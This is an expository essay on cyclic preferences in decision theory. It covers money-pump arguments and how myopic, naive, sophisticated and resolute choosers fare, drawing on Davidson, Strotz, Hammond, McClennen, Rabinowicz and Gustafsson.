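# Resolute, sophisticated and myopic choice as responses to cyclic preferences

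## Cyclic preferences and the ways of choosing over time

Cyclic preferences are strict preferences that form a loop, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The standard view in decision theory is that such preferences are irrational. The best-known argument for this view is that someone who knows about the loop can offer the agent a series of trades, each attractive when offered, that leave the agent having paid for something it could have kept for free. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump. In the first published example, from 1955, a professor bribes a dean for one contract after another.

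Whether the agent loses its money depends both on its preferences and on how it chooses when one choice leads to another. It may take each offer as it comes, predict its later choices and allow for them, or settle on a plan and keep to it. If one of these methods prevents the loss even though the preferences remain cyclic, then perhaps the method of choosing was to blame and the preferences themselves are harmless. Philosophers and economists have argued about this possibility for some seventy years.

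### Strict preference and transitivity

An agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when it likes X at least as much as Y but does not like Y at least as much as X. It is indifferent between them when it likes each at least as much as the other. Strict preference and indifference are attitudes rather than choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) notes that most philosophers and decision theorists treat a preference as a judgement that explains what the agent chooses. On this view, an agent can prefer one thing and choose another.

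Preferences are transitive when they carry over from pair to pair: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z. It follows that A ≻ B and B ≻ C should bring A ≻ C with them. The cyclic agent has C ≻ A in that place, and by the definition of strict preference it cannot have both. Its preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. (Transitivity can also fail without a loop of this kind. Somebody who prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, has intransitive preferences and no cycle of strict ones.)

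No utility function can represent cyclic preferences. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers, so the cycle here would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete (the agent can compare every pair). A cyclic agent therefore cannot follow the usual advice to pick the option with the highest utility, and it needs some other guide when choosing among three or more options.

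### How a sensible person comes to have a cycle

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives an example with three cups of coffee, where A has one lump of sugar, B has two and C has three. The drinker cannot taste the difference between A and B or between B and C, and prefers less sugar when two cups taste the same, so A ≻ B and B ≻ C. But A and C do taste different, and the drinker has a sweet tooth, so C ≻ A. The drinker could state a reason for each preference; the wish for less sugar decides whenever the difference in taste is too small to notice.

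The drinker could tell A from B indirectly, because A tastes different from C and B does not, but this does little to break the cycle. Inferring that B is sweeter adds no sweetness that the drinker can enjoy. Gustafsson uses the same indirect comparison to answer a separate worry about when two outcomes count as the same.

Other cycles don't depend on limits of perception. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) considered an agent that judges options on three criteria and prefers one option to another if it is better on at least two of the criteria. For example, the agent might compare flats on rent, size and quiet.

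| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
| Size | B | C | A |
| Quiet | C | A | B |

Suppose someone comparing three flats in pairs prefers whichever is better on two of three criteria: rent, quiet and size. Flat A beats B on rent and quiet, B beats C on rent and size, and C beats A on size and quiet, so the preferences form a cycle. This is the voting paradox that Condorcet described in 1785, with criteria in place of voters.

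Counting criteria is a crude way of weighing them, and requiring a larger majority does little to prevent cycles. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz 2000) shows this with a hundred options and a hundred criteria, where each criterion's ranking is shifted one place along from the last. At each step round the loop, including the one that closes it, ninety-nine of the hundred criteria favour the move.

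Rabinowicz also borrows an example from George Schumm in which the rule for combining criteria is very hard to dispute. The rule is to prefer an option that is better in some respect if the agent is indifferent in every other. A buyer who cares about shades is choosing among three boxes of Christmas-tree balls, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The red ball in box C is visibly nicer than the one in A, while the red ball in B lies between them, too close to either for the buyer to tell apart. Similarly, A's blue ball is visibly nicer than B's, with C's in between, and B's green ball is visibly nicer than C's, with A's in between. Any two boxes therefore differ visibly in only one colour, and by the rule the buyer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

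Writers disagree about whether people with cyclic preferences are making a mistake. In *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?*, Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988) catalogued situations in which people can systematically choose in cycles even though the situation is transparent and the chooser reflective. *Voting paradox with a single voter* finds the Condorcet pattern in one person who weighs the attributes of risky options, and concludes that such choices can be justified. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022), Baumann argues that transitivity binds a rational person only in some cases. John Broome, by contrast, holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", and that a fully described option cannot become more or less desirable merely because the alternatives change. On his view, if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the drinker has to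 give up at least one of the three judgements.

That dispute depends on what a preference is, and neither side can settle it by giving more examples. The money pump argument is supposed to avoid the dispute. It is meant to be an objection to cyclic preferences, whatever their origin, based on what the agent would do.

### Decision trees and four ways of choosing

A decision tree is a diagram of all the choices an agent may face in sequence. Each point of choice is a node, and each branch from a node leads either to an outcome or to another node. A plan specifies a choice at each node the agent would reach by following the plan.

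The textbook example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through, has two nodes and no cycle. Ulysses is sailing home to Ithaca and must pass the island of the sirens. At the first node, he can sail unbound or have his crew tie him to the mast, which gets him home with some humiliation. If he sails unbound, he reaches a second node within earshot of the sirens, where he can continue home or stay on the island for good. Before the voyage, he ranks his three possible plans from best to worst: sail unbound and continue home, get home tied to the mast, or sail unbound and stay on the island. Once he hears the song, he will prefer staying to continuing home.

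A myopic agent makes each choice as if it were the only one they will ever make. A myopic Ulysses compares sailing tied to the mast with sailing untied, ignoring the choice he will face when he hears the Sirens, and leaves the ropes off. When he hears their song, he compares staying at the island with sailing on, and he stays.

Naive choice involves a little more thought. The agent considers all the plans, picks the one that looks best now, and takes its first step without asking whether he will carry out the rest. A naive Ulysses picks "unbound and then home". At the second node he prefers the island, so he drops the plan and ends up where the myopic Ulysses did.

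Myopic and naive choice are different, although they lead to the same result here and the encyclopedia's entry puts them under a single heading. Suppose someone owns a bicycle, would rather have a canoe, and likes a tent less than either. One neighbour offers a tent for the bicycle, and another will then offer a canoe for the tent. The myopic chooser compares the tent with the bicycle and refuses. The naive chooser sees that swapping twice leads to the canoe, and makes both swaps. The difference matters for cyclic preferences because a myopic agent in a series of trades compares only two things at a time, whereas a naive agent has to compare the results of all its plans at once.

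Sophisticated choice works by backward induction. The agent predicts what it would choose at the last node, then uses that prediction to choose at the earlier node. At the second node Ulysses would stay with the sirens, so at the first he is choosing between the island and getting home in ropes. A sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. He does better than the naive one but gets only his second-best outcome. The tree contains a plan with a better outcome, but he rejects it because he predicts that he would not keep to it.

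The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the fullest theory of resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and carrying it out even at nodes where the agent would choose differently without it. By this definition alone, a resolute Ulysses sails unbound, hears the song, wants to stay, and sails home anyway. Unlike a myopic or sophisticated Ulysses, he gets what he most wanted at the outset.

Ulysses is a doubtful example of resolute choice, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, resolute choice departs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that his case does not meet, because the song changes his attitudes. By the time he reaches the second node, he no longer has the wish that the plan was meant to serve. By contrast, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, stipulate that the cyclic agent's preferences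 stay the same from the first node to the last, while the options still available to it change. Because its earlier and later selves have the same preferences, it is more puzzling that they should need protection from each other, and perhaps less strange that the later self should keep to the earlier one's plan.

The sophisticated chooser relies on separability, the principle that what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. When Ulysses predicts his choice at the second node, he considers only how he will then compare the island with home, not the plan he made beforehand. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes resolute choice as an approach on which having adopted a plan can change what the agent chooses. When the plan leads the agent to choose against a present preference, separability fails.

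### A with a small loss attached

A money pump works only if the agent pays at some point. An agent could escape every pump by refusing to pay for anything, so the argument needs a reason why the agent should ever accept a loss.

This is because an agent that prefers A to B should be willing to accept some loss, perhaps a tiny one, to have A rather than B. If A− is A with that loss attached, the agent prefers A to A− but still prefers A− to B. The loss can be of anything the agent cares about, and need not be money. Gustafsson remarks that freely losing money is not irrational if one does not prefer having more of it. For the coffee drinker, A− could be a one-lump cup that costs a penny, provided that avoiding the second lump is worth a penny.

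The agent's preference for A over B may be too slight to outweigh the loss of even the smallest coin, or the smallest noticeable loss of pleasure. Gustafsson therefore replaces A− with a lottery that yields A with probability p and A− with probability 1 − p, where p is less than 1 but can be arbitrarily close to it. For some such p, the agent should still prefer the lottery to B. The exploiter then gains only some of the time, but risks nothing by trying.

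One comparison is left over, between A− and C. The agent already prefers C to A, and A− is only a worse version of A, so it is plausible that it prefers C to A− as well. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz put the whole pattern in a single line:

C ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A−

A− therefore has the same place in the cycle as A, preferred to B but less preferred than C. The only difference is that A is better than A−.

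### Choosing from a whole cycle

A naive or a resolute agent has to begin by picking a plan, which is already hard with cyclic preferences. Suppose that the agent's plans lead to A, A−, B and C. The agent prefers C to A, A to B, and B to C, and prefers both A and C to A−. The obvious rule is that an option is permissible if the agent prefers no other available option to it, but this rule permits none of the four. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, say that one problem with cycles is that they paralyse a decision maker who faces more than two options.

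Rabinowicz questions whether an agent must reject an option just because another option beats it. On this account, to prefer A to B strictly is to judge that A, and not B, would be worthy of choice if those were the only two options. That judgement doesn't settle what is worthy of choice from a larger set, so an option that loses to one rival may still be a reasonable pick when there are three or four. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still rationally choose when all its members are available, and vicious if the agent cannot. The cycle of flats looks benign because the three stand in exactly the same relation to one another, so it is natural to call them equally worthy of choice and take any of them. But the members of a benign cycle need not be equally worthy of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), the philosopher Chrisoula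 Andreou has argued that some outcomes within a loop can be acceptable and others unacceptable, on grounds that go beyond the agent's preferences.

Anyone who calls a cycle benign needs a rule for choosing from it. Gustafsson uses the uncovered-choice rule, which comes from the work of Thomas Schwartz. Y covers X if the agent prefers Y to X and also prefers Y to everything that it prefers X to. The rule permits an option if and only if no available option covers it. It can therefore permit X even when the agent prefers Y to X, as long as the agent prefers X to some option that it does not prefer Y to.

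| Option | Loses to | Beats | Does anything cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B, A− | No: C does not beat B |
| B | A, A− | C | No: neither A nor A− beats C |
| C | B | A, A− | No: B beats neither A nor A− |
| A− | A, C | B | Yes: A beats A−, and A also beats B |

So the agent may choose A, B or C, but not A−. This seems right. The agent has equal reason to choose each member of the original loop, and so no ground for ruling any of them out, but choosing A− would be wasteful when A is available for free.

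The answer depends on the rule. An earlier proposal by Schwartz finds the smallest groups of options that no option outside the group beats, and permits choosing anything in them. Here the only such group is all four options, because A− beats B and so can't be left out. That rule therefore lets the agent choose A− when A is still available. To say that paying for A is a mistake by the agent's own standards, a defender of cyclic preferences needs the uncovered-choice rule or something like it, not just the claim that the cycle is benign.

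A resolute agent can keep to a plan only if it has been able to adopt one. Rabinowicz holds that an agent with a benign cycle can escape the pump by being resolute, but that an agent with a vicious cycle would be in a much more troublesome predicament.

The rule's verdicts also change as options become unavailable. At the start, the rule excludes A− because A covers it. Once A is gone, no remaining option covers A−, and the agent's preferences among A−, B and C form another cycle, so the rule permits all three. If only A− and B remain, the rule requires A−. An agent that reapplies the rule at each node may therefore permissibly end up taking the one option it initially ruled out.

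## 1955 to 1986: the money pump and the reply from foresight

The money pump first appeared as an illustration in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, where Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) set out to state formal conditions that any rational ranking must meet, whatever it ranks. One of them is that strict preference is transitive. They considered the objection that somebody might prefer A to B and B to C today, and C to A tomorrow, and replied that if A has changed in value overnight, tomorrow's A is a different alternative. They had more difficulty with the case of a man they called Mr. S.

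Mr. S. can have one of three academic posts: full professor at $5,000 (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C because in each case the higher rank is worth more to him than the extra $500. But he thinks the extra $1,000 for C outweighs the higher rank of A, so he prefers C to A.

Davidson and colleagues conceded that each of these reasons might be good, but objected that preferences are supposed to be a basis for choice. A rational choice, they held, picks an alternative to which the agent prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such alternative. They added the scene with the bribes only after making this argument. A department head (a dean in Gustafsson's retelling) knows what Mr. S. prefers and offers him B in place of C for $25. Mr. S. pays, then pays another $25 to move from B to A, and starts to walk away satisfied. The department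 head calls him back, having "just realized" that Mr. S. would rather have C than A, and offers to arrange that too. The scene ends there, when Mr. S. has paid $50 and is one payment away from the post he started with. They credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. Gustafsson traces the later name "money pump" to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips in 1965.

The scene may not have been an argument at all. Gustafsson doubts that its inventors meant to show Mr. S. paying for something he could have kept for free. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, reads it as an example that attaches a monetary cost to an inconsistency Mr. S. would have had anyway. If so, the case against his preferences depends on the claim that he can't choose rationally among the three posts, and a defender of cyclic preferences can reply that his cycle is benign.

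Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, gives a reply of this kind, using John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering and staying at home to visiting Rome. Maurice also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could go mountaineering would look cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, which will seem cultured rather than cowardly. Levy accepts that Maurice may have no real cycle, since staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering may be a different option from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. But he argues that agents who have no good reason to divide their options so finely can also choose happily from all three.

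A series of trades avoids this dispute. As Rabinowicz points out, each offer in the pump is a choice between two options, so having a benign cycle does not protect an agent who takes the offers one at a time.

### Exploitability and irrationality

Howard Raiffa took up the argument in 1968. Rabinowicz cites Raiffa's discussion and the 1955 paper for what he calls the orthodox view, that cyclic preferences are irrational because of what happens to people who act on them. Rabinowicz splits this view into two claims. The exploitability claim is that an agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to a money pump. The irrationality claim is that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational.

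One can accept that people with cyclic preferences are exploitable and still doubt that they are irrational. In 1974 Burros objected that a money pump need only cost its victim a negligible amount. The philosopher Frederic Schick later answered that any payment is enough to show irrationality, so long as the agent could have kept the item for free. On this view the loss is a sign of irrationality, and its size doesn't matter much.

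Levy quotes David Lewis on a related argument about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss although the bettor finds each bet acceptable. Lewis thought that being open to such a loss mattered as a symptom of holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He considered the danger itself unimportant, as "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around".

This diagnosis fits Mr. S. imperfectly, because he never puts two values on the same swap and would always pay to swap B for A. He does value the three swaps differently when they are taken together than when they are taken singly, but Rabinowicz, citing Schick, notes that a whole made of valuable parts need not itself be valuable. *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* also questions the inference from exploitability to irrationality. Bar-Hillel and Margalit call the penalties of a cycle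 at least a nuisance, but argue that removing the cycle can sometimes be worse than keeping it.

The exploitability claim is easier to test, because one can draw the tree and see what each kind of chooser would do.

### The standard pump at $20 a trade

In Gustafsson's version of the story, Mr. S. already holds A, and the dean offers him C, then B, then A again, at $20 a trade. If he refuses any offer, the dean makes no more.

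| Node | What he holds | Offer, for another $20 | Result if he refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A |
| 2 | C, having paid $20 | B | C less $20 |
| 3 | B, having paid $40 | A | B less $40 |

If he accepts at node 3 as well, he ends with A less $60. The pump needs charges too small to reverse any of his preferences, so that he ranks the four possible results in this way:

A less $60 ≻ B less $40 ≻ C less $20 ≻ A ≻ A less $60

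The dean could go round again, and keep going until Mr. S. was ruined, but one round is enough for the argument.

A myopic Mr. S. compares only what he holds with what the dean is offering. At node 1 he prefers C less $20 to A, so he pays. At node 2 he prefers B less $40 to C less $20, and pays again. At node 3 he prefers A less $60 to B less $40, so he pays a third time and leaves with the contract he brought in, $60 poorer.

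A naive Mr. S. who uses the uncovered-choice rule may aim for A, for C less $20 or for B less $40, but not for A less $60. Suppose he aims for B less $40. He accepts the first two offers, as planned, and intends to refuse the third at node 3. But at node 3 only B less $40 and A less $60 are left, and he prefers A less $60, so he pays again and ends up with the one result he ruled out at the start.

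The naive chooser would have refused the first offer and lost nothing if he had aimed for A. If he had aimed for C, the rule would have let him either stop at node 2 or go on. So he may or may not lose the $60, whereas the myopic chooser is certain to lose it.

### Schick's objection

Both of these choosers act as if they did not know the dean's plan. Schick objected in 1986 that a person with cyclic preferences need not be so unaware. Once he sees "which way the wind is blowing", he may well reject an offer and so stop the pump.

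The objection matters because the pump is supposed to show that something is wrong with the agent's preferences, and a perfectly rational person can also lose money to somebody who knows more. If I sell you my umbrella in the morning and buy it back at twice the price in the afternoon, because you had read the forecast and I hadn't, my loss doesn't show that anything is wrong with my preferences. Rabinowicz therefore holds that the agent must know at least as much as the would-be exploiter, including any plan the exploiter has. Thomas Schwartz also made the point about unequal knowledge in 1986. According to Gustafsson, Briggs has since suggested a slightly different test, which is whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects.

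The 1955 example seems to fail both tests. Mr. S. is walking away when the department head calls him back, so he can hardly have expected a third offer.

Even if Mr. S. knows about all three offers from the start, it is not obvious where he should stop. Levy and Piper both describe Schick's remedy as noticing the pattern after a few trades and refusing to continue. In the standard pump this would be a poor defence. After two trades he holds B and has paid $40, and he preferred A to B all along, so by his own preferences he would be worse off stopping there than if he had never traded. He would also have to turn down A less $60, which he prefers to what he has. (A resolute chooser might do that, but Schick's objection doesn't obviously call for resoluteness.) If foresight is to save Mr. S. without requiring him to act against his preferences, it has to stop him earlier.

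### Reasoning back from the last offer

A sophisticated Mr. S. reasons by backward induction, starting at node 3, where he would choose between A less $60 and B less $40. He would take A less $60, just as the myopic chooser does. At node 2, accepting B would therefore lead to A less $60, while refusing would leave him with C less $20. He prefers C less $20, so he would refuse. At node 1, he will end with C less $20 if he accepts and keep A if he refuses, so he accepts.

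So he trades once, becomes an assistant professor and stops. The dean has made $20, but Mr. S. has paid it for a post he prefers to his old one and couldn't have got for free. He would prefer B less $40 to C less $20, and he could reach it by trading twice and then stopping, but he knows he would not stop at B. Missing that result is a weak objection to his choice, though, because for each of the four possible results there is another he prefers.

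Rabinowicz thinks it reasonable to assume that Mr. S. prefers C less $20 to A less $60, but he also checks the alternative. If Mr. S. preferred A less $60, he would accept the offers at nodes 2 and 3. He would see at node 1 that accepting the first offer meant paying $60 for the post he already had, so he would refuse and keep A.

The result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, provided that a refusal ends the offers. In Rabinowicz's proof, the agent can always keep what it started with by refusing the first offer. It correctly predicts where accepting would lead, so it accepts only if it prefers that outcome to what it has. It therefore either keeps what it started with or ends with something it prefers.

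He also shows that the agent will stop before completing the first round. Suppose the dean plans many rounds and Mr. S. foresees ending with B after five trades, having paid a total of $100. He would already hold B after two trades, having paid $40, and could keep it by refusing the next offer. He would rather have B for $40 than for $100, so he would stop there, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning rules out any other result that takes a full round or more to reach, because he could have had the same post earlier and for less money.

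A common objection to backward induction is that it requires the agent to trust its own later rationality even at nodes it could reach only by choosing irrationally. According to this objection, an agent who has just made a mistake has no good reason to be confident of making no more. Rabinowicz replies that the objection doesn't apply to the three-offer pump, where only node 3 comes after a mistake. No choices follow node 3, so what is rational there doesn't depend on predicting later ones. The objection does apply to longer pumps. For these, he suggests that an agent who starts out firmly convinced of its own rationality could treat a few deviations as isolated slips, so long as the pump is not too long.

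The cycle still leaves the sophisticated Mr. S. open to manipulation. The dean can't make him lose, but can influence which post he ends up with by choosing which offers to announce. If the dean had announced only the first two offers, Mr. S. would have kept A, because he would have foreseen that accepting C led to B, and he prefers A to B. With the third offer added, he takes C. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a similar weakness in people who escape a cycle by discarding each option as soon as it loses a comparison. Whoever sets the order of the comparisons can pick the winner. To get B chosen, for example, they can compare A with C first, so that C eliminates A, and then B eliminates C.

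The charge in the money pump argument is different, however. It is that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited, and on this point opinion turned against the orthodox view. McClennen thought resolute choice a better policy than sophisticated choice, but he agreed in 1990 that backward induction was enough to stop the pump, and that the pump worked only on myopic choosers. Rabinowicz argued in 1995 that sophisticated choosers were safe, and he later called it the modern view that an agent with cyclic preferences cannot be pumped if it shows foresight. His proof assumed that the offers end once the agent refuses one, and in 1997 he found that an exploiter who kept making offers after a refusal could pump a sophisticated chooser.

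## 1956 to 1997: from consistent planning to resolute choice

Sophisticated choice is almost as old as the money pump, but it came from economics and had nothing to do with cyclic preferences. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to live on for some period and makes the best possible plan for using it. He concluded that the consumer would generally not follow the plan, even if nothing unexpected happened.

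### Strotz's consumer

The trouble comes from how the consumer discounts the future. At time τ, Strotz's consumer values a plan C at

∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where u(C(t), t) is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and λ(t − τ) is a weight that depends on how far away that date is. As time passes, τ increases and all the weights move forward with it. A plan that was best under the old weights may not be best under the new ones.

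Suppose a saver weights satisfaction this year at 1, next year at 0.6 and the year after at 0.5, and gets one unit of satisfaction from each dollar she spends. In 1956 she can plan to spend $100 in 1957, or to wait and spend $130 in 1958. The first is worth 60 to her and the second 65, so she plans to wait. But in 1957 the $100 is worth 100 and the $130 only 78, so she spends the $100.

If her weight for two years ahead had been 0.36, which is 0.6 × 0.6, she would have preferred the $100 in both years. Strotz proved that consumers who keep reconsidering are sure to confirm their original plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, meaning that each extra year of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. He saw no reason why people should naturally have such weights. He supposed that most of us start life giving extra weight to the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach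 us to plan as if we didn't.

Strotz called consumers who never notice the problem spendthrifts. Those who notice it can precommit by removing the later option or attaching a penalty to it. His examples included Christmas savings clubs and his own decision to take his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though he gave up interest by doing so. Precommitment isn't always possible, and when the future is uncertain people also want to keep their options open. The alternative, which Strotz called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow.

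If a bank offers the saver an account that locks her money away until 1958, for a fee of $5, she will pay it. The remaining $125 is worth 62.5 to her in 1956, which is more than the 60 she would get by leaving her later self free to choose. If no bank offers such an account, she accepts that she will spend the $100 in 1957 and makes her other plans accordingly.

The saver could also wait until 1958, as she planned in 1956. Strotz rejected this option, holding that it is not rational to keep following a plan merely because it was the best one at an earlier date. He described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals". On this view, the saver in 1957 has different preferences from the saver in 1956 and no obvious reason to defer to her. The implications are less clear for an agent with cyclic preferences, whose earlier and later selves have the same preferences.

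### Hammond's test

The economist Peter Hammond, who named sophisticated choice in 1976, extended Strotz's analysis beyond consumption. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that Hammond thought the essential problem was the reversal of preferences between one node and the next, whatever its cause. His example was a person who would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but would no longer want to stop once addicted. This person's decision tree has the same shape as the one Ulysses faces.

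In the late 1980s Hammond made a much stronger claim. He derived two axioms of standard decision theory, ordering and independence, from a requirement of consistency across decision trees and a principle he called consequentialism, that acts have value only through their consequences. Ordering requires preferences to be complete and transitive. Independence requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you also prefer a 30% chance of the first to a 30% chance of the second, when the other 70% brings the same prize in both cases.

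According to Hammond, an agent that violates either axiom can face a tree in which it plans one thing and later does another, although it has learned nothing new. It may then follow a plan whose consequences are worse, by its own preferences, than those of another plan it could have followed. Cyclic preferences violate ordering, so they fail this test. The test does not require an exploiter, since it applies whether a dishonest dean or chance has set up the tree.

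### Four conditions

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) was largely a reply to Hammond. McClennen broke the consequentialist argument into separate conditions and asked which of them an agent could reasonably reject. Lotito lists four conditions, and the standard money pump can illustrate them all. In it, Mr. S. has four plans, which lead to A, C less $20, B less $40 and A less $60.

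Under McClennen's simple reduction condition, an agent that settles everything with one choice at the start should rank its plans exactly as it ranks their results. If Mr. S. had to commit to one of the four plans in advance, he would only need to ask which result he wanted.

Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence is the principle that plans acceptable when the agent commits itself all at once should also be acceptable when it has to carry them out step by step.

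Dynamic consistency requires that the choices an agent finds acceptable on reaching a node be the ones its acceptable plans specified for that node.

Separability, on which the sophisticated chooser relies, requires the agent to treat the rest of the tree as if it were a new problem.

Mr. S. can't satisfy all four conditions. Suppose he finds B less $40 acceptable at the start, as the uncovered-choice rule allows. The first two conditions then allow him to adopt the plan of trading twice and stopping. When he reaches node 3, dynamic consistency requires him to stop. But separability requires him to trade again, because he would take A less $60 over B less $40 if offered a fresh choice between them.

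McClennen showed that the conditions together imply both ordering and independence, so the same conflict arises for any agent that violates either axiom. Such an agent has to give up at least one condition, and the three kinds of chooser give up different ones.

| Condition | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reduction | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Choosing at once agrees with choosing step by step | Keeps | Gives up | Keeps |
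| Dynamic consistency | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps |
| Separability | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |

McClennen followed Strotz in calling the first of these choosers myopic, but this chooser compares whole plans before starting, so "naive" is more accurate. The naive chooser adopts the plan for B less $40 and drops it at node 3. The sophisticated Mr. S. avoids that by never adopting the plan. He violates the second condition, because he would accept A, C less $20 or B less $40 if he could commit in advance, but accepts only C less $20 when he has to choose step by step. The resolute Mr. S. adopts the plan and keeps to it, so at node 3 he chooses differently than he would if the choice were new.

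### Why give up separability?

Dynamic consistency requires an agent's plan and later choice to agree, which a sophisticated chooser achieves by fitting the plan to the choice it predicts, and a resolute chooser by fitting the choice to the plan. Dynamic consistency does not determine which approach is right. Separability would require the sophisticated approach, so McClennen asked what justifies separability. In the chapter *Reinterpreting dynamic consistency*, he concluded that theorems like Hammond's were not enough to establish the axioms as principles of rationality, partly because the theorems left open which plans an agent can feasibly carry out.

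The same assumption lies behind attempts to prove the axioms by showing that violators are exploitable. According to a Cornell dissertation, *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* (2000), McClennen questioned two premises of these arguments, separability and plan reduction. Plan reduction combines the first two conditions in the table. McClennen conjectured that anyone who accepts both premises and violates the axioms is open to exploitation. The dissertation shows that even this is too strong, because some violations of the axioms don't make an agent exploitable.

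In 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave a direct reason for doubting separability. He argued that a risk the agent has already run has been consumed but is still relevant. Somebody who has just come through a large chance of getting nothing is in a different position from somebody who never faced that chance, even if both now have the same options. Lotito treats Machina's model as equivalent in substance to resolute choice. But Machina's reason doesn't help Mr. S., who has run no risks. To justify refusing the last trade, Mr. S. would have to say that his plan still matters at node 3, or that it matters that he could once have had A for free.

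McClennen's main argument was the pragmatic one that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. He illustrated how the choosers differ with a gamble adapted from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. At the first node, the agent can take a ticket that pays $2,401 with a 34% chance and $1 otherwise. If it turns the ticket down, it has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second node, where it can take $2,400 for certain or a 33/34 chance of $2,500.

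Many people would take the certain $2,400 if they had only the second choice to make. But they would also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, because the chances seem about the same and the prize is bigger. These preferences violate independence, although they don't form a cycle. Suppose the agent has both preferences, and the extra dollar on the ticket isn't enough to change them.

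| Chooser | What it does | What it gets overall |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Turns down the ticket, meaning to gamble, then takes the certain $2,400 | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing |
| Sophisticated | Takes the ticket | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Turns down the ticket and gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

The naive chooser ends up a dollar worse off than if it had taken the ticket, however the chance events turn out. In *Formalizing a pragmatic perspective*, another chapter of the 1990 book, McClennen argued that agents who violate the axioms can avoid such difficulties by not choosing myopically. The sophisticated chooser avoids this loss, but doesn't get the result it most wanted at the start.

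McClennen also argued that a sophisticated chooser will sometimes pay for help that a resolute chooser does not need. Suppose that, in place of the ticket, a broker offers to take the gamble at the second node on the chooser's behalf for a fee of $1, payable whatever happens. The sophisticated chooser predicts that it would otherwise take the certain $2,400, so it prefers to hire the broker if the fee is small enough. A resolute chooser takes the same gamble without the broker and is $1 better off in every case.

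This is a strong argument if the agent could have carried out the plan alone. McClennen himself stated the obvious reply in *The feasibility of resolute choice*, which is that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, so those who try to be resolute end up behaving like myopic choosers. If that is right, the sophisticated chooser, like the saver with her locked account, is paying for something it couldn't otherwise have had, so the dollar isn't wasted.

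Whether resolute choosers do better "by their own lights" also depends on which of their preferences count. They do better by the preferences they have at the start, when they compare whole plans. At the second node, they would rather have the certain $2,400 than the gamble they are about to take, if they consider only those two options. To count the gamble as the better result even then, McClennen has to give the earlier comparison more weight, which a defender of separability will not accept.

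### The resolute chooser in the standard pump

The resolute Mr. S., like the naive one, first uses the uncovered-choice rule to exclude A less $60. Rabinowicz rules out the same outcome with a weaker assumption, that an agent able to choose from the whole cycle won't choose to pay for what it could keep for free.

If Mr. S. picks A, he refuses the first offer. If he picks C less $20, he accepts one offer and refuses the next. If he picks B less $40, he accepts two and refuses the third. In all three cases, he avoids paying $60 to end up where he started.

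These plans require different amounts of resolve. He completes the plan for A with his first refusal, so he never has a chance to abandon it. The plan for C requires him to refuse B less $40 at node 2, although he prefers it to what he holds. But A is no longer available by then, so the uncovered-choice rule permits all three remaining results, and the plan only picks one of them. The plan for B requires the most resolve, because at node 3 only two results are left and he prefers the one he has planned to refuse.

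A sophisticated Mr. S. also avoids the pump, ending with C less $20. The resolute Mr. S. has two more results to choose from, but he does no better, because whichever he gets, he would prefer one of the others. An argument that an agent with cyclic preferences should be resolute rather than sophisticated needs a pump that sophisticated choice doesn't avoid, such as Rabinowicz's pump with repeated offers.

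None of these plans is available to Mr. S. if his cycle is vicious. McClennen assumed that cycles are never vicious. Rabinowicz quotes him as saying that "a method of evaluation must leave the agent with something to choose", and notes that this view requires every cycle to be benign.

The requirement sounds reasonable, but cyclic preferences may not meet it. Davidson and colleagues started from much the same requirement and concluded that Mr. S.'s preferences were irrational. McClennen's assumption therefore needs support from something like the uncovered-choice rule.

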